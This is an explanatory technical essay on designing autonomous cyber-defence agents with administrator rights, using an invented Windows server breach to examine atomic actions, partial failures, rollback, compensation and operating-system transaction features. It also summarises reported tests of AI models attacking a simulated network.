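# Autonomous cyber-response with administrator rights: all-or-nothing actions, failure reports and rollback

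## What an autonomous response agent does with administrator rights

An autonomous response agent is software that chooses and carries out defensive actions on computers or networks, with or without a person's approval for each action. Much security software only raises an alarm and leaves the response to a person, but a response agent itself stops programs, installs patches, edits settings, disables accounts or cuts a machine off from the network. Nearly all of these actions require administrator rights, which let the agent change any program, setting or account on a machine. Those rights also let it do damage. If it stops halfway through a repair, it can leave a server worse off than the attacker did. Its designers therefore have to work out how far they can make its actions all-or-nothing, what it should report when an action fails, and who can reverse what it has done.

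In an invented but ordinary case, a company has a Windows server that sends invoices to customers at 2 a.m. each day. The job runs under a local account called "invoices", which exists only on that machine. An attacker who has stolen the account's password signs in from outside and installs a program that copies customer files and sends them away. The attacker also adds a startup entry to the registry, the Windows settings database, so that the program starts again whenever the attacker signs in. At 1:30 a.m., monitoring software raises an alarm about the outgoing traffic.

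A human administrator would take roughly the following steps. An ordinary user couldn't take any of them, because Windows separates each account's programs and settings from those of other accounts and protects machine-wide settings from all ordinary accounts.

| Step | Why it needs administrator rights |
|---|---|
| Read the security log to see when the account signed in, and from where | The log covers everyone's activity, so Windows closes it to ordinary users |
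| End the malicious program and sign the attacker out | Both the program and the session belong to another account |
| Delete the startup entry | The entry sits in another account's part of the registry |
| Keep a locked copy of the program file as evidence, then delete the original | The file lies in another account's private folder |
| Disable the "invoices" account | Only an administrator may change other people's accounts |
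| Install the update that closes the hole through which the attacker got the password | The update replaces system files that every program shares |
| Block the attacker's address in the firewall | Firewall rules apply to the whole machine |

The order of the steps matters. Disabling a Windows account stops new sign-ins but leaves an open session running, so an administrator who only disables the account has not stopped the theft. If the administrator deletes the startup entry while the malicious program is still running, the program may restore it. Disabling the account also stops the two o'clock invoices. An experienced administrator might remember this, but software will take it into account only if someone has given it the means to do so.

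### The case for speed

The usual argument for letting software act by itself is that damage continues while the administrator delays. In the half hour before the invoices are due, customer files keep leaving the server. Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018) made this argument for equipment in combat in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*. They wanted the response to start at the speed of the systems under attack, "not at the (low) speed of human decision making", and added that a vehicle out of radio contact may have no security specialist to wait for.

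Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests what AI models can do as attackers, released results on 1 December 2026 for Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's builders had modelled the likely threats, put the design through a security review and not deliberately left a way in. It was only in April that the institute reported the first model to complete its earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

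*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs for GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of computing. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The test conditions favoured the attacker, however. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also mentions a setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and the absence of any security team watching the network. The missing security team matters most for automatic response. Fifteen hours is enough time for an alert team to notice an intruder, discuss it and disable an account by hand, so the test does not show that defenders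 must react in seconds. It is better evidence that attacks are cheap to run and hard to staff against. Someone who pays $168 per attempt can attack many networks at once, at night and over public holidays, and few companies can keep enough administrators on duty to match.

Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes an account by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of real attacks in which AI agents tried one internet-facing service after another, took some offline and gained a foothold in others. The attackers used common tools against old weaknesses but, in the agency's view, could now work more quickly, persistently and cheaply. The agency wants its own AI agents for defence. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a plan for agents that find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure,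 and Computer Weekly reports that they might do so without human intervention.

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) disputes that machine-speed attacks are new. It cites WannaCry, ransomware from 2017 that used no language model, spread between networks entirely by itself and reached between 3 and 16 million computers. If attacks have run at machine speed for that long, the case for fast automatic response is old. That case does not by itself show that an AI model should choose the response, since a simple rule that blocks an address may be fast enough.

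Defenders also have more to lose from haste. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thought defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers can. (Martin also noted that attacks had not yet risen to match the record pace of software patching; the incidents that Whitehouse quotes came to light two months later.) One reason for the imbalance is that an attacker whose software crashes the invoice server loses only one victim among many, while a company whose own agent crashes it has caused the kind of damage it wanted the agent to prevent.

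### The NATO design and its all-or-nothing rule

The requirement that a response agent's actions be all-or-nothing appears in the work of a NATO research group, IST-152, which ran from September 2016 to October 2019 with members from the US Army Research Laboratory, the French company Thales and several European universities and institutes. The group designed a reference architecture, a general plan of parts and connections from which different countries could build software that works together. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), the second and much revised release, came out in September 2019 and gives the agent its name. The agent is a design on paper, and to the group's knowledge, nobody at the time had one with these abilities.

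The agent works aboard a single military vehicle, ship or drone where malware has infected, or may have infected, at least one computer. In peacetime, sensors would send their data to a central office, where analysts would work out a response. In combat, the enemy may jam the radio, or the crew may have to keep radio silence to avoid detection. The crew are unlikely to have the skill or time to clean a computer, and a drone has no crew. The agent must therefore be able to do most or all of the job alone, though Kott and colleagues also want a remote controller to observe and direct it whenever the link allows.

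In one example, a maintenance computer carries malware into a parked vehicle. The malware searches the vehicle's network for the battle management system and alters one of its configuration files. Agents on the different subsystems detect the search and the unscheduled change and warn one another. The radio system's agent then makes the radio refuse any configuration change that lacks elevated privileges, which stops the malware from taking over a channel. Finally, the agents isolate their subsystems and start recovery.

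Kott and colleagues divide the agent's work into five functions:

- Sensing and world state identification collects data about the machine and compares them with known patterns of trouble. On the invoice server this is where the agent would connect the odd traffic with the new startup entry.
- Planning and action selection draws up possible plans, predicts where each would lead, and picks one by its effectiveness, speed and risk. If the situation is urgent, the agent takes one of the first plans available.
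- Action execution carries out the plan in the scheduled order and checks the results.
- Collaboration and negotiation exchanges information with other agents, a command centre or a person.
- Learning uses the outcomes to improve the rest.

Administrator rights belong to the action execution component. Kott and colleagues want it to manage every typical task of a system administrator. The main ones they list are installing, removing and updating software, modifying the registry, managing users and reading logs. They also include recording a baseline of the machine's normal condition. These tasks cover most of the table above. Ending a program and deleting its file would fall under a separate antivirus function. The component also has integrity checks and decoys such as fake files.

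Kott and colleagues require the executing component to hold administrative privileges and to run only atomic actions, so that "either all the operations are completed or nothing occurs". Pairing these requirements is sensible, because the more an agent may change, the more harm it can do by stopping partway. But they do not explain how to make actions atomic. The only means they offer is a protocol such as OpenC2, a standard language for passing commands to security tools. Such a protocol can carry the order to install an update, but it cannot control what happens if the installer fails after replacing half the files.

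The rule also applies only to individual actions, whereas the same document defines a plan as a whole sequence or branching graph of actions. A plan could therefore stop after its second step even if every action in it were atomic. The agent is designed to check whether each action was done, not done or done wrongly, report why any action failed, and adjust the rest of the plan. But Kott and colleagues leave the question of how it should revise a plan already under way to later research, and the invoice server would be half repaired at that point.

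They acknowledge that the agent's actions may "break" the friendly computer, disable important software or corrupt data, and that nobody can guarantee otherwise. They accept this risk because, in war, the alternative may be death or destruction at the enemy's hands. They also restrict destructive actions, such as deleting software, to the computer on which the agent resides, and place them under rules of engagement. The wartime justification does not apply to a company's server. If the agent holds back there, the result may be that some more files are stolen before an administrator arrives forty minutes later, so the damage from breaking the machine is much harder to justify.

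### What the terms mean on the invoice server

An atomic action either completes in full or leaves no effect. Disabling the "invoices" account comes close, since Windows only has to change one flag in the account's record, so the account is never left half disabled. An update installer, however, replaces many files one after another, and a power cut can leave only some of them replaced unless the installer has built-in protection.

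A transaction is a group of operations that the system either keeps together (a commit) or abandons together (an abort). The agent could treat three of the repairs as one transaction: deleting the startup entry, deleting the program file and disabling the account. If the program is still running, Windows will normally block the deletion of its file. The agent then aborts, putting the startup entry back and leaving the account enabled. The machine is consistent again, but the attacker still has the program, the startup entry and the account, so an abort is not automatically the safe choice in security work.

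Without a transaction, the same failure produces a partial state, in which only some steps of the plan have taken effect. Suppose the agent disables the account at ten to two and then crashes. The theft continues because the attacker's session was already open, and the invoice job fails at two o'clock when it tries to sign in. Both the attack and the response are now harming the company, even though the agent's one action was atomic.

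Rollback means returning a system, or part of it, to an earlier state recorded in a checkpoint. For the account, a line of text recording that it was enabled and what permissions it had may be enough. A checkpoint of the whole server is a copy of its disk. Restoring last night's copy erases every invoice record the server has saved since, and it also brings back the malware if the attacker broke in before the copy was made.

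Rollback cannot undo some effects. An administrator who re-enables the account at nine restores the setting exactly, but the invoices still did not go out at two. Sending them at nine is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an effect nobody can erase. No change to the server can retrieve the customer files from the attacker's computer either, so the company can only warn the customers and replace any passwords the files contained.

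## What theory says can be made all-or-nothing or undone

The all-or-nothing action is much older than the response agent. Database engineers had made it work by about 1980 for jobs such as moving money between two bank accounts. A transfer needs two changes, a subtraction and an addition, and if the computer crashes between them the money disappears. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, compared the solution to a wedding: after the minister's last words either both parties are bound or neither is. Two years later Haerder and Reuter, in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, named the four properties that such a transaction needs, whose initials spell ACID:

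- Atomicity: the transaction is all-or-nothing, and the user knows which way it ended.
- Consistency: a transaction that finishes normally leaves only legal results. A transfer must not create money.
- Isolation: other transactions running at the same time cannot see the changes before the commit.
- Durability: once the transaction has committed, its results survive any later crash.

The database achieves atomicity by keeping a log. Before it changes a balance, it writes a record to permanent storage with the transaction's name, the item, the old value and the new value. If it changed the balance first and crashed before writing the record, the old balance would be lost. When the work is done, it adds a record to mark the commit. After a crash, a recovery program reads the log, repeats any committed changes that had not reached the disk, and restores the old values for any transaction without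 a commit record. The recovery program may crash too, so Gray requires undo to be idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once.

Undo also depends on isolation. Suppose a second transaction reads the reduced balance, rejects a payment and commits. If the transfer then aborts, the bank has rejected a payment because of a deduction that was undone. Databases prevent this by locking the items a transaction is using.

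### Actions that a log cannot take back

Some actions, such as dispensing cash, cannot be undone by restoring an old value. Gray calls these real actions. A database delays them until the transaction commits, and any later correction requires a new, compensating transaction.

Two designs apply the same delay to LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. *Cordon* (2026) treats a whole task as one transaction and holds back external effects until the system has validated everything together. *Atomix* (2026) separates running a tool from making its effects permanent, because restoring a snapshot cannot recall an effect that has already left the system. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) reworks all four ACID properties for LLM agents, but its version of atomicity rolls back or compensates only "recoverable effects"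 and so omits the difficult cases, in which effects cannot be recovered.

Delaying a real action, one that can't be undone, is more suitable for sending an email than for stopping an attack. On the invoice server, ending the malicious program is a real action because the program's memory is lost, but customer files keep leaving while the agent waits. It is more sensible to stop the theft immediately, outside any transaction, and to group only the later repairs in one.

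A plan that covers both the server and a separate company firewall needs a further protocol, two-phase commit. A coordinator first checks whether every participant is ready. A participant that replies yes can no longer back out on its own, and the coordinator sends the commit command only if all reply yes. This requires each machine to be able to prepare a change without yet making it.

### Why a live computer is different

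A database can isolate transactions because programs reach its records through the database software. No single program controls access to everything on the invoice server. While the agent works, backup software writes files, an administrator edits settings, and the attacker may be making changes too. They will not all wait for the agent's locks, and locking the whole machine would stop the business the agent is protecting. Cleaning up after an attack can also take hours, while Gray noted that the known methods suited short transactions, which lasted a second or two in the largest banks and airlines.

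If others change the machine before a rollback, restoring an old value may erase their work. For numbers, Gray proposes logging the difference instead of the old value. If one transaction adds 50 to a balance and a second adds 20, the database can undo the first by subtracting 50 without affecting the second. Gray admitted that nobody knew how far this method could be generalised. It doesn't help with an account that is either enabled or disabled.

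Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways to undo an agent's edits to text files. After the agent edited a file, another writer changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other writer's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit in all four. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file unchanged. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its original state but also destroyed a row somebody had added since. These tests were small, and no two writers ever acted at once, but they show that an undo can do harm even when it returns the machine exactly to its checkpoint.

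### How often a plan stops halfway

Suppose a repair plan has five atomic steps, each of which independently succeeds 98% of the time, and the agent stops at the first failure. The plan finishes on about 90.4% of machines (0.98^5). On 2%, the first step fails and nothing changes. The other 7.6% have only some of the steps applied.

| Result | Machines per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All five steps done | 904 |
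| Nothing done | 20 |
| Stopped after one step | 20 |
| Stopped after two steps | 19 |
| Stopped after three steps | 19 |
| Stopped after four steps | 18 |

That leaves 76 of every 1,000 machines half-changed, in four different states. For a plan of *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p*, the half-changed share is *p* − *p*ⁿ. Ten steps at 98% leave 163 machines in 1,000 half-changed, while five steps at 99.9% leave 4. Real failures are less independent than this formula assumes, because identical servers with equally full disks will all fail at the same step.

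The number of half-changed machines also depends on which steps are likely to fail. If all the risk were in the first step, just as many plans would fail, but no machine would be left half-changed. An agent can catch some failures early by checking disk space, permissions and locked files before it changes anything. It can also try to undo the completed steps when a later one fails. If that works 95% of the time, about 4 machines in 1,000 remain half-changed, and the agent has to identify them.

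### The case against general rollback

In *On system rollback and totalised fields*, Burgess and Couch (2021) call the belief that engineers can build a general undo button for arbitrary software systems "a persistent myth". They begin by distinguishing two ways of changing a setting. A relative change adds to the current value, as when an administrator gives a web server five more threads. An absolute change overwrites the value, as when the administrator sets the number of threads to 15.

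Relative and absolute changes can both be written as *Y* = *aX* + *b*, where *X* is the value before the change and *Y* the value after it. Recovering *X* means calculating (*Y* − *b*)/*a*. In a relative change *a* is 1, so the inverse is simply *Y* − *b*. In an absolute change the result does not depend on the old value, so *a* is 0 and the inverse would require dividing by zero. For example, a server set to 15 threads may have had 10 before, or 4, so restoring the old number requires a saved copy of it.

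Many administrative commands set a value regardless of what it was before, so an agent that may need to undo one has to record the old value first. This applies even to a setting with only two possible values, such as whether an account is enabled. Suppose a colleague disabled the account "invoices" last month. If an agent disables it again and later "undoes" this by enabling it, the agent will have opened an account that was closed when it arrived.

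Saving old values lets the agent undo only its own changes. To account for other changes, Burgess and Couch distinguish a journal from a history. A journal lists, in order, the changes that someone deliberately applied. A history is a series of snapshots of the machine's complete state, so it also captures changes that nobody entered in the journal. In their example, an administrator removes a firewall, a virus infects the system, and the administrator puts the firewall back. According to the journal, the two changes cancel out and the machine is back in its original state, but it still has the virus.

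Their lemma generalises the example. Reversing the journal returns a machine to its starting state if and only if every operation in the journal has an inverse and the machine is deterministic. In their model, a deterministic machine is closed, meaning that it changes only in response to recorded inputs. They consider such machines very rare in practice. Snapshots do better than a journal because they can restore a value after an overwrite, but they restore only what they captured.

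The lemma rules out a guarantee that an undo will work, but a particular undo may still succeed. Restoring one account flag usually works if the agent saved the old value and nobody else has touched the flag. The argument is also consistent with database practice, where engineers keep old values in the log and isolate the part of the system they want to reverse. The problem arises when a designer promises the same for a whole server without isolating it. Burgess and Couch also point out that restoring only part of a system can produce a combination of settings that it never had and nobody intended.

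### Repeating the desired state

Burgess and Couch would abandon rollback in favour of convergence, in which someone defines the state that the machine should be in and software keeps applying operations that lead there from any starting point. If *C* is such an operation and *q*₀ is the desired state, then *C* turns every state *q* into *q*₀ and leaves *q*₀ unchanged, so repeating it does no harm. Cfengine, a configuration tool that Burgess created, works this way. One application is not enough because, as Burgess (2000) had already explained in *On the theory of system administration*, users constantly push a live system away from the ideal that its policy defines.

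For the invoice server, the policy might specify that the startup entry is absent, the account is disabled, the update is installed and the attacker's address is blocked. An agent that crashes after two steps can start again from the first step without knowing where it stopped, because repeating the finished steps changes nothing. In the five-step example, repeating the run once raises the number of finished machines from 904 to 994 per 1,000 and cuts the number of half-changed ones from 76 to 5. These figures assume that failures are random. If the malicious program keeps its file locked, the same step will fail again.

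Convergence has limits, which Burgess and Couch largely acknowledge. Each operation throws away the old value, so the tool cannot restore it unless someone saved a copy. The tool also cannot undo harm done while the machine was in a bad state, such as the theft of files. It repairs only what the policy covers. In the firewall example, the machine fully satisfies a policy that requires a firewall even while the virus is still on it.

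Each setting can also have only one policy. If the company's configuration tool is set to keep the "invoices" account enabled and the response agent is set to keep it disabled, each will keep reversing the other, and the account's state will depend on which ran last. The company would have to make the agent change the shared policy, so that the configuration tool also keeps the account disabled.

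### Sagas and compensating actions

A company may still want to be able to undo a long plan without locking the server while it runs. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a way to do this for databases. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, and other transactions can run between them. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence succeeds or compensating transactions amend the completed part. If the third step fails, the system compensates for the second and first steps, normally in that order.

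Although each short step in a saga is atomic, the saga as a whole is not. Others can see its intermediate results and act on them before any compensation runs, so re-enabling "invoices" may still come too late for the two o'clock job. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of the theory, notes that actions often cannot be reversed when software deals with the real world, and finds no accepted standard theory of compensation.

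The compensations can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) treats each one as a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies. An agent that removes its own administrator rights halfway through a plan may be unable to compensate for anything it did earlier. Gray suggested recording the name and inputs of each compensating transaction when the original step runs. As a last resort, that transaction could send a person a request for help.

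Letting an LLM agent work out the compensation after something has gone wrong is risky. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a model's answers to match each tool with its compensation, since the model may invent one. Gray's older method avoids this risk because the engineer chooses the compensation in advance and can test it.

On a machine under attack, compensation can be as unsafe as an abort. If the update fails to install after the agent has disabled the account and blocked the address, reversing the whole saga would undo the containment along with the failed repair. The designer has to mark the steps that should stay in force when later ones fail.

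### Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

Researchers have begun to label each action before an LLM agent takes it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes. "Idempotent" actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent (the term usually has a broader meaning). "Reversible" actions have an exact inverse, "compensable" actions can be put right only at a cost, and "irreversible" actions cannot be put right at all, or only at a prohibitive cost. Zhai, Li and Wang argue that these limits come from the actions available to the agent. A better planner cannot unsend an email, though an engineer may be able to provide a tool that delays sending it.

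Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a default rule. R0 actions have no external effect, and the agent may proceed. For R1 actions, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, so it may act and then notify someone. R2 actions can be compensated at a bounded, knowable cost, and the agent must ask first or stay within an approved budget. R3 covers actions whose recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, along with changes to access, credentials or availability. The agent must ask before every R3 action. R4 actions are irreversible, and the agent may never take them autonomously.

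Exact restoration has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the right to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Applied to the invoice server, the definitions give roughly this result:

| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the security log | R0 | Reading leaves the server as it was |
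| End the malicious program and sign the attacker out | R3 or R4 | Both affect access or availability; R4 if the program's memory held the only copy of some evidence |
| Delete the startup entry | R1 or R4 | R1 if the agent saved the entry first; R4 if no copy exists |
| Delete the program file | R1 | The agent has kept a locked copy |
| Disable the "invoices" account | R3 | It changes access and stops the invoices |
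| Install the update | R2 or R3 | Uninstalling may be good enough, but a restart interrupts the service |
| Block the attacker's address | R3 | It changes who can reach the server |

The R1 entries overstate how fully an action can be undone. An attacker who notices that the startup entry is gone knows that someone is responding, and will still know it after the entry is restored. Compensation is also not always milder than the original action. Sending the late invoices at nine is itself R4, because it delivers information to outsiders.

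Under the default rules, the agent could delete the startup entry and the program file by itself at 1:30 a.m., but it would have to wake someone before taking any of the steps that stop the theft: ending the program, disabling the account or blocking the address. Zhai and colleagues would probably call disabling the account reversible, since they give setting and unsetting a flag as an example of a reversible action. They consider the stored value, whereas Waghmare and Sufi also count its effects while it is in force. This second approach accounts better for the missed invoices, but it makes the agent wait in an emergency. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes cannot replace a judgement of severity, and a company would need that judgement to decide which R3 actions to approve in advance.

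The labels are also uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 agent tools, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of them with suggestions from an AI system. Of the 148 that received a rating, 75 matched the draft, and 67 of the others were rated harder to undo than in the draft. One tool drafted as R1 saves changes in Git, a system that tracks versions of files. Its documented undo worked in ordinary tests, but not when a merge was pending. In that case, the undo restored the files but lost the record of the merge.

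Many LLM agents cannot undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, finds that rollback is the rarest capability and that reversing effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, is rarer still.

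## What operating systems offer for software, settings and accounts

How much of a repair an agent can undo depends largely on what the operating system provides for each kind of change. Windows can make several registry changes as one transaction and can reverse a failed installation, but it cannot restore a program the agent has ended. It is also unclear whether programmers can rely on some of these tools, and Microsoft advises against using one of the most useful.

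### Registry settings and files

Microsoft's *Kernel Transaction Manager* describes a transaction engine that has been part of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, since Vista. Transactional Registry uses the engine for settings, and Transactional NTFS uses it for files on NTFS, the usual Windows file system. A program creates a transaction, receives a handle that identifies it, and passes the handle to every file or registry function that should take part. It then commits all the changes or rolls them all back. One transaction can therefore cover both the malware's startup entry and its program file.

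The "invoices" account is harder to include in a transaction. For anything other than files and the registry, a programmer must first write a resource manager, a service that can take part in the engine's transactions. The ordinary Windows functions for disabling an account don't accept a transaction handle, so an agent that uses them must disable the account in a separate step.

Malware could also disrupt registry transactions. According to Microsoft's *RegCreateKeyTransactedW function (winreg.h)*, Windows rolls back a transaction if a program operates on the same registry key (a folder of settings) from outside the transaction before the commit. All of an account's ordinary startup entries share one key, so malware that keeps rewriting its own entry could repeatedly cancel the agent's deletion. The agent should end the malware's process first and keep the transaction short.

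Programming mistakes can also leave changes outside a transaction. A transaction on a registry key does not automatically cover the keys inside it, and the usual function for deleting a key works outside the transaction. Microsoft's *Working With Transactions* says a rollback can happen "for many reasons and at any time", so the agent can't count the startup entry as deleted until the commit has succeeded.

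Microsoft still documents Transactional NTFS but warns that future versions of Windows may not include it. Its page on the registry function carries no such warning. In *Alternatives to using Transactional NTFS*, the company explains that very few developers had adopted the feature, mainly because of its complexity, and that it was considering deprecating it, the usual first step towards removal. Porter, Hofmann and colleagues (2009) describe one source of this complexity in *Operating System Transactions*: two unrelated programs can each lock a file that the other needs, so their developers have to write code that times out and retries.

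Microsoft recommends a different replacement for each use. To change a single file, a program should write the complete new version under another name and then swap it for the original, for example with the Windows function ReplaceFile. Changes that involve several files and the registry should be made with an installer, and structured data should be stored in a database. An agent can edit configuration files by swapping in a new version and keep the old file as its saved copy. For the malware, it makes more sense to delete the startup entry in a registry transaction and rely on a locked copy of the program file than to build a new agent on a feature that may disappear.

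Administrators rarely call these functions directly. They use PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, whose support for them has shrunk. In the older Windows PowerShell, the Start-Transaction command opens a transaction, but Microsoft (2015) noted that only the registry supported it by default. Microsoft's *Differences between Windows PowerShell 5.1 and PowerShell 7.x* reports that the newer version dropped the transaction commands because of "very limited usage". It also dropped the commands that create a system restore point and return the machine to it. To use these features, an LLM agent that works by writing PowerShell commands therefore needs the older version or a helper program that calls the Windows functions itself.

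### Installing and removing software

Windows Installer, the standard Windows service for installing software, comes close to making installation all-or-nothing. According to Microsoft's *Rollback Custom Actions*, it writes a rollback script as it installs, which can reverse each step, and it keeps a hidden folder with a copy of every file it deletes. If the installation fails, it runs the rollback script and puts the files back.

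The weak point in an installer's rollback is the custom action, code that the package's author adds for work the installer has no standard step for. A custom action might stop a service (a program that runs in the background) or convert a database. If it changes the system directly, the installer cannot always reverse it. The author can supply a matching rollback action, which should also work if the original stops halfway. Revenera's *Sequencing Rollback Custom Actions*, part of the manual for a tool that builds installers, gives the example of a custom action that deletes files. Without a matching rollback action, the computer may be unstable even after the rollback has finished.

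Commit actions, which run only after the main installation script has succeeded, pose a further problem. If one fails, the installer starts a rollback, but the rollback may not undo everything the commit action did. A package lists its custom actions in a table, so before installing anything, an agent can check whether an action has a corresponding rollback action, but not whether that rollback action works.

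Rollback may also be turned off. Microsoft's *Disable rollback* describes a policy that stops the installer from recording the original state. The policy is mainly meant to save disk space, but it also keeps a malicious user from interrupting an installation to study the leftover data. With the policy on, a failed update may leave a mixture of old and new files, so the agent has to check the setting before installing an update.

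Rollback covers only installations that fail. After a successful installation, the installer deletes the rollback script and the saved files. If an update installs without error but later breaks the invoicing program, the agent has to uninstall the update or install the previous version, and this new action can also fail.

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, installs software with a package manager called dpkg. According to the manual page *dpkg(1)*, it backs up a package's old files as it unpacks the new ones, so that it can restore the old ones if something goes wrong. It also runs scripts supplied by the package before and after unpacking. These scripts can change anything on the machine, and the backup does not cover their changes.

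An interruption can leave the package in one of several partial states defined by dpkg. A package is "half-installed" if installation began but did not finish, "unpacked" if its files are in place but configuration has not begun, and "half-configured" if configuration began but did not finish. One command lists such packages and suggests repairs, and another finishes configuring all the packages that are waiting. The usual repair therefore continues to the state the administrator wanted, much like the convergence that Burgess and Couch prefer to rollback.

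Downgrading a package is riskier. By default, dpkg will replace a newer version with an older one, but it does not check whether other packages need the newer version, and it gives no warning if the change breaks them. Its command for verifying installed files is no use against an intruder who has also changed the records. *dpkg(1)* describes the command as an integrity check, not a security check.

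Rolling back a security patch reopens the flaw it fixed, even if the rollback works perfectly. If the update on the invoice server fixed the flaw that let the attacker get the password, uninstalling the update lets the attacker exploit that flaw again. The agent may still have to uninstall it if the invoicing program no longer starts, but it should first block access to the vulnerable program in some other way, such as with a firewall rule. A plan should therefore include this step, along with "uninstall", in the undo for "install patch".

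### Keeping the old version beside the new one

NixOS, a version of Linux, never overwrites installed files, so it doesn't have to restore them if an installation fails. According to NixOS's *How Nix Works*, every version of every package has its own folder, with a name computed from everything that went into building it. Upgrading adds new folders and leaves the old ones alone. NixOS treats configuration files the same way.

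Nix's *Profiles* explains how the package manager switches from one version to the next. Each change produces a new "generation", a set of links to the packages that should be active. While Nix builds generation 43, a single link still points to generation 42. When 43 is complete, Nix atomically switches the link to it. A rollback moves the link back to 42 without restoring any files. If the power fails during a full system upgrade, the machine starts in either the old configuration or the new one. An administrator can also choose an older configuration from the startup menu, which helps if the new one doesn't start.

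Other systems apply the same idea to larger pieces. OSTree stores complete versions of a Linux system's files and selects one at startup. Android phones commonly have two system partitions, A and B. A phone running from A installs the update on B and restarts from there. If B doesn't start properly, the phone goes back to A. Updates installed this way take effect only after a restart, which would interrupt the invoice server.

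These designs let the agent switch programs and settings reliably, but they don't cover data. On NixOS, the /var folder, where databases usually keep their records, does not belong to any generation. A rollback therefore doesn't erase the day's invoices, but if the new version of a database program has converted its records to a new format, the old version may be unable to read them. A running program may also keep using the old files after the switch, so a server can have the patched version installed while the flawed one still answers requests. The agent has to restart the program before it can treat the flaw as fixed.

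### Accounts

A local Windows account has a name and a security identifier. When an administrator gives an account named "invoices" permission to read a folder, Windows records the account's identifier, which it never reuses for another account. Microsoft's *Security identifiers* gives the example of an employee who leaves a company and later returns. The administrator has deleted the old account, so the employee's new one gets a new identifier and none of the old access.

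An agent that deletes the "invoices" account and later creates one with the same name and password has therefore not undone the deletion. The invoice job can sign in, but it can't open the folders the old account could open. To restore that access, the agent would need a record of every permission the old account held, on this server and on any other machine that recognised it. Disabling the account instead leaves its identifier and all its permissions in place. Microsoft's *Release history of modules and cmdlets* lists separate commands for disabling, enabling and removing a local account, so a company can let its agent disable and enable accounts but reserve removal for people.

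Disabling a Windows account does not end its open sessions. This is because Windows, according to Microsoft, creates an access token at each sign-in containing the account's identifier, rights and groups, and the programs in that session rely on the token. Removing the account from a group does not affect an open session either, since the session keeps the old list of groups.

The attacker still knows the old password, so an agent that re-enables the account without changing the password lets the attacker back in. To restore the account safely, the agent has to set a new password, give it to the invoice job, and only then re-enable the account.

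On Linux, creating an account may stop halfway. Porter and colleagues point out that the system stores the details of local users and groups in three files, which have to agree. The usual tool can replace each file safely but cannot replace all three together. If the machine crashes after the tool has written the first file, the new user can't sign in. Running the tool again fails because the name is already in the first file, so the tool reports that the user exists and stops. An administrator has to repair the files by hand. Because the action is not idempotent, an agent that only repeats failed commands could not recover from the crash.

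### Transactions for the whole system

Porter and colleagues modified Linux to make TxOS, an operating system that can put such changes into a single transaction. A program marks the beginning and end of the transaction with two system calls, which are requests to the kernel. Everything done between the two calls, including the work of other programs that the first one starts, takes effect together or not at all. An ordinary installer can therefore run inside a transaction with little or no rewriting, whereas the Windows engine requires each file or registry operation to specify its transaction.

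When a transaction first uses something in the kernel, such as the record that describes a file, TxOS gives the transaction a private copy. Other programs keep using the original. TxOS replaces the originals with the changed copies when the transaction commits, and discards the copies if it aborts. If an outside program tries to change something the transaction is using, TxOS either makes it wait or aborts the transaction. A live computer normally lacks this isolation, which preserves the files that other programs wrote during a failed installation.

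The cost in speed was modest. These are the average times from Porter and colleagues with results that survive a crash, except for the last row, which shows ordinary work outside any transaction:

| Task | Ordinary Linux | TxOS |
|---|---|---|
| Install the OpenSSH package with dpkg | 0.8 s | 0.9 s |
| Build the text editor nano | 3.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Install the program Subversion | 1.7 s | 2.9 s |
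| Build the Linux kernel | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 28 s |

Single system calls slowed down much more, taking 6.6 times as long on average when each ran in its own transaction, but few programs would use transactions that way. Some tasks that write many small files became faster because TxOS wrote the changes to disk in one batch.

The researchers also tested this guarantee. They gave TxOS a faulty OpenSSH package from Ubuntu, another version of Linux. The installer reported an error, TxOS rolled everything back automatically, and no other program had been able to read the bad files. In a simulated computer, they cut the power during a series of transactions more than 1,000 times. Each time, the disk held all the changes from committed transactions and none from uncommitted ones. In another test, an attacking program tried to swap a file between a victim program's permission check and its use of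 the file. TxOS made the attacker wait until the victim had finished.

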